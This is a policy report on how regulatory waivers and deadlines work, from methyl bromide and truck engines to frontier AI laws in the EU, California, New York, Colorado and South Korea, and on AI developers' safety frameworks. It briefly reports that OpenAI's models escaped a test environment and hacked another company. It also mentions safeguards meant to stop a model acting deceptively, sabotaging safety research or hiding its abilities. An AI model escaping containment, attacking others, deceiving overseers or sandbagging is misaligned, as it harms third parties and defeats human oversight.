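The first year went much less well. The United States received about 9,500 of the 16,050 tonnes authorised for 2005, equal to 37% of its 1991 baseline. According to the campaign group Pesticide Action Network, it had already cut its use to 30% by 2002. Some of the 37% could come from stocks, but the treaty still authorised more methyl bromide for the first year of the ban than the country had used three years earlier. The group blames the economic part of the test, which let growers argue that existing alternatives cost too much.

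From 2005 to 2013 the members authorised between 12% and 20% less than countries asked for. Most of the decline therefore came from smaller requests rather than refusals. Applying was a nuisance because a US round could take up to three years, with growers applying in 2012 for the 2015 season. Growers who expected the committee to ask about alternatives every year also had a reason to try them. But alternatives were improving anyway, and the figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

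UNEP's experts warn that some of the fall may have come from farmers using up old stocks. They suspect that countries still hold about 1,000 tonnes of stocks that nobody has to report.

The same treaty exempts methyl bromide used to kill pests in goods about to cross a border, with no annual request and no expiry date. Countries have kept using roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for this, without the steady decline seen on farms. This difference is what we would expect if having to ask every year helps reduce use, though border treatments may also be harder to replace because importing countries often require them.

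### Truck engines: paying to be late

Since 1977, the US Clean Air Act has let manufacturers sell heavy truck engines that exceed a new emissions limit if they pay a fee on each one, called a nonconformance penalty. EPA offers these penalties only if the limit takes substantial work to meet and at least one manufacturer is likely to be behind for technical reasons. EPA also sets a higher limit that no engine may exceed, even if the manufacturer pays the fee.

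The law says that the fee must remove any competitive disadvantage to the companies that complied. EPA works it out in several steps:

1. It estimates how much more an engine that meets the new limit costs than one at the higher limit. This includes the truck owner's extra running costs.
2. It calculates the average of that cost and the cost near the expensive end of the range, at the 90th percentile.
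3. It charges nothing for an engine exactly at the new limit and more as emissions rise. An engine at the higher limit pays the 90th-percentile cost.
4. It tests engines from the production line to see how far they miss, and raises the fee every year.

A late manufacturer at the higher limit pays more per engine than most of its rivals spent on complying, so it gains nothing by holding out. A company that cannot comply yet can still sell engines. EPA does not have to judge whether the company's excuses are true, but it does have to estimate the cost of compliance accurately.

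#### Navistar's engines

The best-known user of the scheme was Navistar, formerly International Harvester, which had sued EPA over car emissions in 1972. From 2010, heavy truck engines could emit no more than 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour. Navistar's rivals met the limit by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust. Navistar instead recirculated exhaust gas through the engine, so drivers had no urea tank to refill, but its emissions stayed above the limit. It made up the difference with credits it had earned on cleaner engines in earlier years.

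By late 2011 the credits were running out. In January 2012 EPA issued a rule letting manufacturers sell engines that emitted up to 0.50 grams for a fee of at most $1,919 per engine. The rule took effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment.

Mack, Volvo and other rivals sued, and on 12 June 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. An agency may skip public comment if it has good cause, but the judges thought this exception was for emergencies. They saw no threat to safety or the environment, only to one manufacturer that had chosen the wrong technology. The court did not rule on whether the fee was high enough.

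EPA then took comments and issued a final rule, in which the top fee for heavy trucks was $3,775, nearly twice the earlier fee. The increase supports the rivals' complaint that Navistar had been paying too little, and suggests that the comment period was useful. In December 2013 the court threw out the final rule too, because EPA had changed its test for "substantial work" without proper notice.

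The question hardly mattered to Navistar by then, because it had announced in July 2012, less than a month after the first ruling, that it would adopt the urea system. The company was also losing customers and spending heavily on warranty repairs, so the fee may not have been the reason it switched.

### What kept the waivers temporary

| | Container scanning | Small-company audits | Methyl bromide on farms | Truck engines |
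|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Secretary of Homeland Security | SEC, then Congress | Other countries, after expert review | EPA |
| What the applicant had to show | Nothing; the Secretary certified two of six obstacles | Small size | No feasible alternative, and market disruption | EPA found the limit hard and a manufacturer behind |
| Public record | Report to Congress | Published rules | Amounts and uses, by country | Published rule and fees |
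| Expiry | Every two years, renewable | Stated dates, then none | Usually every year | None, but the fee rose yearly |
| Duty meanwhile | Department reported its plans | Managers' own reports, from 2007 | Use stocks first, research alternatives | Stay below a higher limit |
| Payment | None | None | None | Fee on each engine |

Three of the four cases had stated expiry dates, so a date cannot explain why only the farm waivers shrank. The more important difference may be who had to act to keep the relief going. A small US company kept its relief automatically as long as it stayed small, whereas a government that wanted methyl bromide had to make a fresh case to other countries, some of whose farmers had already stopped using it and would gain nothing from a generous decision.

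The number of companies or countries given relief also mattered. Nearly 6,000 companies benefited from the audit exemption but held only about 6% of the value of US shares, so they formed a large lobby for relief that seemed to put few investors at risk. By contrast, as countries gave up methyl bromide, fewer remained to defend the waivers. But these four cases were chosen because their outcomes are known, so they can't show how much each design choice contributed.

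### Fair to whom?

The traditional legal argument for waivers appears in *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), in which the D.C. Circuit told the US broadcasting regulator to seriously consider well-argued requests. The court compared waivers to a safety valve, because a regulator that can excuse unusual cases can keep its rule strict for everyone else. It also required the regulator to explain what made a case special, to prevent favouritism.

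*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the Harvard law professors David Barron and Todd Rakoff, distinguishes waivers that fix an awkward case from "big waivers", which let an agency set aside the central requirements of a law. They argued that big waivers let Congress write a detailed rule without knowing whether it will work, because the agency can replace it if it doesn't. This is useful when Congress is too divided to update its own laws. They also thought big waivers were no worse for democracy than the usual practice of passing a vague law and letting an agency fill in the details, as long as the agency must meet conditions and courts can review what it does.

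The No Child Left Behind Act required every pupil in US state schools to be proficient in reading and maths by 2014, a target no state was going to meet. From 2011 the Education Department waived this requirement for states that adopted new academic standards and ways of evaluating teachers. More than 40 states received waivers. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because it would not tie teacher evaluations to state test scores. In 2015 Congress replaced the law and dropped the target. The waivers provided experience with another approach, but they also let the department demand policies that Congress had never made compulsory.

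That power worries Richard Epstein, a law professor who attacked the practice in *Government by Waiver* (2011). A firm that depends on an official's goodwill will be slow to criticise the official, and a firm without connections may not get a waiver. He pointed to the health insurance reform of 2010, under which officials excused more than 1,200 insurance plans from limits on capping patients' annual benefits. Those waivers ended in 2014, when the full ban on annual caps took effect.

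Some evidence supports the charge of favouritism. Veljko Fotak and colleagues studied companies that asked for exemptions from US tariffs on Chinese goods after 2018. Companies that had donated to Republicans, who then held the presidency, were more likely to succeed, and those that had donated to Democrats were less likely to. Officials decided thousands of requests one by one, often with little explanation, which is roughly the opposite of what the Administrative Conference had recommended in 2017.

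But the audit case shows that waivers do not always favour firms with the most lawyers. The SEC gave relief to the companies least able to pay for expert help, and it used a size limit that officials could not adjust to favour particular firms. The drawback was that companies could stay under the limit to qualify. A fee also treats all firms alike, but firms can still argue over how high it should be, and Navistar and its rivals all had lawyers to do that.

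The Administrative Conference advises agencies to rewrite a rule that repeatedly leads to the same waiver. That advice would have suited the container mandate, which two secretaries in a row could not or would not carry out. It is riskier where firms can comply but would rather not. If they know that enough requests will lead the regulator to rewrite the rule, each request brings them closer to a permanent exemption. The treaty members received over 140 requests for methyl bromide exemptions in the first year and left the ban unchanged.

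## Which dates bind frontier AI developers, and how have they moved?

As of December 2026, frontier developers have legal safety duties in the European Union, California and South Korea, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. The EU kept the starting date for its rules on the most capable models but gave developers a year without fines. It delayed its rules for AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, by 16 months. Colorado has moved its date for similar uses twice.

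### Europe: a date that held, with a soft start

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Since 2 August 2025 it has covered companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other firms' products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every such company must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

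Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. They must also notify the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, calls this a waiver. The waiver is unusually narrow because the developer has to show that the model poses no such risk, and can't qualify by showing that compliance would be expensive.

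#### A code that arrived late

The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with comments from more than 1,400 participants. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began.

The Commission kept the August date but promised to be lenient with companies that signed. In a European Commission Q&A, officials said that if signatories did not implement everything at once, the AI Office would assume good faith and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act" during the first year. The European Commission (2025) was more guarded in its FAQ on signing, saying the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat such companies as having broken their commitments.

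Companies that don't sign the Code must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. This gives companies a reason to sign, though the Code is voluntary. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter, and say that Meta declined. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but the Act still binds it.

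The Commission could not fine any provider of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so even companies that refused to sign the code of practice had a year without fines. The extra leniency for signatories was only a promise by officials.

#### Fines since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

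It is less clear how soon the Commission will use these powers. In its Q&A on the Code, it said it would use fines to enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026. But on its help desk for the Act, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, with formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. It added that in one important way nothing would change in August.

It is reasonable for officials to talk to a developer before penalizing it, because nobody has much experience applying these rules and a developer may fix a problem faster if it can discuss it without preparing for litigation. But if the first consequence of being caught is a meeting, the expected penalty for complying only on paper falls, and developers have less reason to finish the work before officials ask about it.

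#### Older models and missing evaluators

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Many of them may never have to, because developers replace models often and may have retired most of the older ones by then.

The Code also has its own exceptions. Signatories should have independent outside evaluators test each new model, and Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It can also skip the test if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

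That second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from holding up a release, which prevents the kind of queue that built up for encryption modules and medical devices. However, the outside check may disappear when evaluators are scarcest, and the developer makes the first judgement on whether it searched hard enough for one.

### High-risk systems: 16 more months

The AI Act's other large set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems are used for listed purposes, including recruitment, credit, insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. Embedded systems are either products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety parts of those products.

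These rules bind a frontier developer only if it provides a system of this kind. If Larkfield sold a tool that ranks job applicants, it would have to manage the tool's risks, check its data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Larkfield would assess the tool's compliance itself, because among stand-alone systems only biometric ones currently involve a notified body.

The original start date was 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for embedded ones. In July 2025 executives at European companies including Airbus and ASML asked for a two-year pause. On 4 July a Commission spokesperson ruled out a delay, saying these were "legal deadlines established in a legal text", according to Prighter's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed amending the legal text that set the deadlines.

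#### A start date tied to standards

The European Commission proposed tying the deadline to its own decision that firms had enough support to comply, which could be technical standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for embedded ones. If the Commission never made the decision, the duties would start on the long-stop dates.

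| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

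The European Parliament and EU governments in the Council both preferred fixed dates, according to Niestadt's research note for members, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a shared concern that under the Commission's plan nobody would know when the rules would start. A Parliament spokesperson gave the law firm Pinsent Masons much the same explanation.

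The fixed dates are the Commission's long-stop dates, so firms got the longest delay the proposal allowed. If the Commission had declared in February 2027 that support was ready, the stand-alone rules could have started that August. The legislators gave up the possibility of an earlier start to give firms a date they could plan around.

Fixed dates also removed an incentive to delay. Industry experts help write European technical standards, and under a conditional deadline, slow drafting would have given their employers more time. Firms could also have lobbied the Commission, which would have decided when the compliance period began, to wait. Neither tactic can postpone a fixed date, though firms can still lobby for a new law to change it.

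The drawback is that the duties now start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. The European Union's amending regulation asks the Commission to have support measures ready in time, but sets no penalty if it fails. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety laws by 1 August 2027, and a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September, three months before the duties start. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Some firms therefore can't yet be sure whether the rules cover them.

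#### Was the delay justified?

The Commission's case for delay rested on failures by public bodies and standards organisations. The technical standards and guidance were late, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Hanane Taidi, who heads a trade association for testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that evaluators could not be officially designated until those authorities existed.

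Firms could have complied despite these problems. A firm can meet the Act's requirements without a European standard, although following one gives it a legal presumption that it has complied. Larkfield could have tested its recruitment tool for bias and written its documentation in 2025, but it would have risked paying for the work twice if the standard later required something different. The missing authorities are the stronger argument for delay. Some countries had nobody to inspect firms, so the chance of being caught there would have been close to zero, and the deadline would mostly have led to paperwork.

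The EU could instead have kept the date for high-risk systems and suspended the fines, as it had done for general-purpose models a year earlier. The duties would then have been in force, so business customers could have insisted on them in their contracts. This would have been harder to run for high-risk systems, because they come from a great many firms and authorities in 27 countries would have had to be lenient in the same way. The most capable general-purpose models come from a small number of companies that the AI Office can talk to one by one.

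The Commission published no comparison of these options. It issued its proposal without an impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But a conditional date and a fixed date were two such options, and within four months the Council and the Parliament's committees had both decided against the Commission's choice. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, but only for the whole package of changes.

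Critics attacked the delay from opposite directions. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, found the changes more cosmetic than real. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) wrote that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The extra time is useful if the standards arrive before December 2027, so her objection depends partly on what the Commission does next. But if the requirements themselves are too heavy, better guidance on how to meet them won't help much.

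*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, argues that the delay showed industry that it can attack rules it dislikes just before they take effect. According to EDRi, companies call a safeguard a burden, ask for "targeted" simplification, and then push for a later date and weaker oversight. Research on deadlines raises the same worry about reputation. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension because the new dates do not depend on standards, but the original date of August 2026 did not depend on them either and was still delayed.

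The EU also attached no conditions to this extension. Its earlier extension for medical devices applied only to manufacturers that had applied for a certificate by a set date. Firms with high-risk AI systems have no interim step to complete before December 2027, so the authorities will have little warning if most are again unprepared.

#### Stronger powers alongside the delay

Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. They paused only the high-risk rules. They did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led the work, described the changes more broadly in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

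The same regulation gave the AI Office more power over frontier developers. With some exceptions, the office now has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding and close the case. This resembles a waiver because an individual company negotiates its own terms, but the office must publish the decision with the company's name and can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments.

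Generative AI systems, including the chatbots and image generators that frontier developers sell, got a much shorter extension. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to mark these systems' output in a machine-readable form, but systems already on sale had until 2 December. The Commission had wanted to give those systems six months and Parliament's committees three, and the two sides settled on four. New bans on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, also took effect on 2 December.

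### How an extension can become permanent

The Act grandfathers high-risk systems launched before its rules for them start to apply, so delaying the start date by 16 months also extended this exemption to systems launched during the delay. Suppose Larkfield launches its recruitment tool in November 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day. Under the new one, it could remain exempt indefinitely, unless Larkfield significantly changes its design.

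Under the regulation's introductory text, a single unit lawfully sold before the date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Legal 500 warns companies tempted by an early launch that a significant later change would bring the system under the rules. Such changes are hard to avoid in software that runs on a frontier model, so the exemption may not last long. But it also gives companies a reason to put off improvements, as medical device makers did.

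How large a change ends the exemption is also open to argument. Under the introductory text, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but under the binding article only a "significant" change ends it. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final date, 2 August 2030, so a private employer could keep using an old system for as long as it worked.

The regulation also gives evaluators some relief. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for embedded systems start. Bodies that have not obtained the designation by then will be unable to assess these systems in the final months before the rules start.

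### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter duties.

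These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their weights. They can choose many of their own commitments, but are then legally bound by them. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

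The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the stricter tier. The law requires no outside audits, so the state depends on incident reports and on whistleblowing employees, whom it protects. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 has no waivers, grace period or grandfathering. Developers have less need for them because they can rewrite their own frameworks if a commitment proves too hard to keep, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This is easier than applying to a regulator for relief, though the public can at least see what changed. The state may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting.

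The date was easy to keep because the largest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so few had much left to do before January. It would have been harder to keep if the bill had required outside audits.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to write more detailed frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signing, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments delayed the start by about nine months, to 1 January 2027, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

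### Colorado: three dates and a different law

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it would bind a frontier developer only if its products were used this way. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and could be fined up to $20,000 per breach. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

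Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with a letter that set out his reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect, so firms knew from the start that he wanted changes. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on a new text and delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

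Both delays only extended the deadline, but Colorado's replacement law also dropped some requirements. A company that spent 2025 building the risk management programme in the original law had therefore paid for some work that the new law does not require. Small American companies saw something similar with the audit rule, which was deferred repeatedly before they were exempted. Colorado's legislators may well have been right that the first law was badly drafted, but firms that waited did better than firms that prepared for the deadline.

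### Washington: overriding the states, or waiving federal rules

AI companies may also hope that the federal government will remove a state's deadline altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other departments to use federal funding to pressure states. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considered too burdensome.

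None of these steps repealed a state law, and an executive order cannot do so on its own. They may still affect how firms prepare. For a firm deciding whether to comply, the chance that Congress or a court will overturn the rule has the same effect as the chance of a waiver, as it did for the coal plants that waited for judges to rule on pollution limits. The effect on compliance with SB 53 is probably small, because publishing a framework costs little compared with installing a scrubber. It would be larger for a state law that required expensive security or outside audits.

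Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, would instead let a company that develops or uses AI ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify a federal regulation. The company would have to describe the expected benefits and how it would limit the risks. The office would pass the request to the agency responsible for the regulation. If the agency did not answer in time, the office would presume it had no objection.

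Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The limit on renewals is a strength compared with the container-scanning law, which has none. The presumption of consent is a weakness because an understaffed agency could approve a waiver by failing to read the request. It also puts the burden on the regulator to object rather than on the company to make its case.

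The bill would have little effect on frontier safety for now because it covers federal regulations, while the main safety duties on frontier developers in the United States come from states. It would matter more if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal standard, since developers could then ask to be excused from the only rule left. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

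### South Korea: duties now, fines later

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the government published it. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and it sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's lifetime. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

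The government kept the start date but said it would impose no fines for at least a year, so the grace period runs until at least January 2027. The duties have legal force during this period, but officials planned to advise firms and to investigate only serious cases, such as deaths.

Fines will matter less in South Korea than in Europe even after the grace period ends, because the maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000. If a developer neglected its safety duties, the ministry would first order it to correct the problem, and could fine it only for ignoring the order. A foreign developer is more likely to worry about the order, which can require it to stop the offending conduct, and about bad publicity in a large market.

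### The dates side by side

| Regime | Start date | Type of date | Type of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Fixed, kept | Grace period until 2 August 2026, with extra leniency for Code signatories |
| EU, general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Fixed, unchanged so far | Grandfathering until that date |
| EU, marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Fixed, kept for new systems | Four more months for systems already on sale |
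| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Fixed, after a proposal for a conditional date | 16-month extension, then grandfathering until a significant change |
| EU, embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | Fixed, after a proposal for a conditional date | 12-month extension, then grandfathering until a significant change |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Fixed, kept | None, but developers can revise their own frameworks |
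| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Fixed, moved before the law took effect | Extension of about nine months |
| Colorado, automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Fixed, moved twice | Two extensions, the second with a narrower law |
| United States, SANDBOX Act (bill) | None | None | Two-year deferrals from federal rules, renewable up to ten years |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Fixed, kept | Grace period for fines of at least a year |

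## Have AI developers met their safety deadlines in substance or on paper?

Most of the large AI developers have published the safety documents that pledges and laws called for, though some were late. Outsiders can rarely check whether the companies do what the documents describe. They learned the most about a company's actual practices from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. By then, California's safety law had been in force for more than six months.

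### A date without a penalty

The industry's first shared deadline was voluntary, and no authority could fine a company that missed it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. The UK government, which secured the pledge together with South Korea, said the companies had also agreed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

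METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which developers have published safety policies in an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early 2025 version and a later update put the 20 signatories in five groups.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
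| A draft by early 2025 and a fuller version in August | xAI |
| A framework later in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At most half of the signatories therefore met the date with a finished framework. The index records only that a document exists. In a report published nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 signatories on what they had promised. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

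The three-cost model would predict an even worse result, since a company that ignored the pledge risked neither a fine nor a ban. But publishing a document costs little, and several developers had started doing so in 2023. Companies that had publicly made promises to governments also had reputations to protect.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published something in time for the summit. Its draft was eight pages long, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, and consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project. The company set itself a new date of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The fuller version appeared on 20 August. xAI had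 in effect granted itself an extension and then overrun it by three months, and the only visible cost was bad press.

### One policy for the law, another for the public

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and already had the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would add a specified safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the older policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the new framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. According to the news site TensorFeed, OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

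TensorFeed sees an advantage in this, because a company can revise its voluntary policy at any time but cannot quietly retreat from the legal one. That helps only if the legal document contains meaningful commitments. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its legal framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

A developer that publishes a thin legal document is not necessarily being cynical. SB 53 penalises broken promises, so a careful lawyer would advise a developer to promise little, however much it intends to do. In the three-cost model, the cost of real compliance is a given, but under SB 53 the developer helps to set it by choosing what to promise. Raising the fine alone would give it more reason to promise less. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, nonetheless thinks the law's open-endedness is arguably a strength,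 because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

In February 2026 Anthropic also loosened its voluntary policy, dropping the core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and had commissioned the case studies of other industries' standards, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

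Small US companies faced similar pressure when they kept their measured size down to avoid an audit. An AI developer has more room to influence the result because it designs and runs the tests that show whether its model has crossed the threshold. Giving up the promise at least removed Anthropic's temptation to bend the tests, but the company did so within two months of a law taking effect that could have made the promise binding.

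Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must provide more detail. Their frameworks need measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' existing frameworks with the Code's measures. Its notes on safeguards show that the companies had left much unspecified.

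| Developer | Framework | What it commits to on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Access controls, monitoring, adversarial testing and more, described as outcomes without measurable steps |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Illustrative examples |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | A review before release, and security levels without the specific measures for reaching them |
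| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | A few examples, with the choice left to each risk assessment |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | General measures that do not correspond to its thresholds |

The institute found no framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledge under its earlier name, Zhipu.

Some of this vagueness is defensible, because a fixed list of security measures could soon be out of date. Google said it expected its concrete measures to evolve substantially. But an outsider will struggle to show that a company broke a promise to do whatever was appropriate.

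### Grading documents

Other studies, including Stelling and colleagues' scoring of twelve frameworks, have found similar weaknesses. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000, but did not score the companies. They found that the frameworks often don't state what the company means by risk, why it set a threshold where it did, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. Most also don't make clear whether the company will give risk management enough money and staff. But some frameworks provide for outsiders to stress-test a model, which the general standards rarely mention.

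*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI on a four-step scale from "strong" to "failing". They range from the rules on sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, which Rost considers the weakest institutional design of the six. One person did all the rating, and Rost accepts that another analyst could reasonably disagree in borderline cases. Under Rost's definition, accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that an independent body can demand an explanation, and that this body can impose consequences. Publishing a framework on a company's website only partly meets the first condition.

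Most of this work assesses what companies wrote. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues, which found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. The Defense Department's auditors could visit a contractor and find that its staff logged in with only a password. SB 53 does not assign anyone to inspect frontier developers this way, and the EU's AI Office has had its inspection powers only since August 2026.

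### Three disputed releases

Without inspectors, most evidence about developers' conduct comes from watchdogs that compare new models with the companies' published promises. One watchdog, the Midas Project, has accused three companies of breaking their promises with releases between August 2025 and February 2026.

The first accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February 2026 and the first model it rated as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

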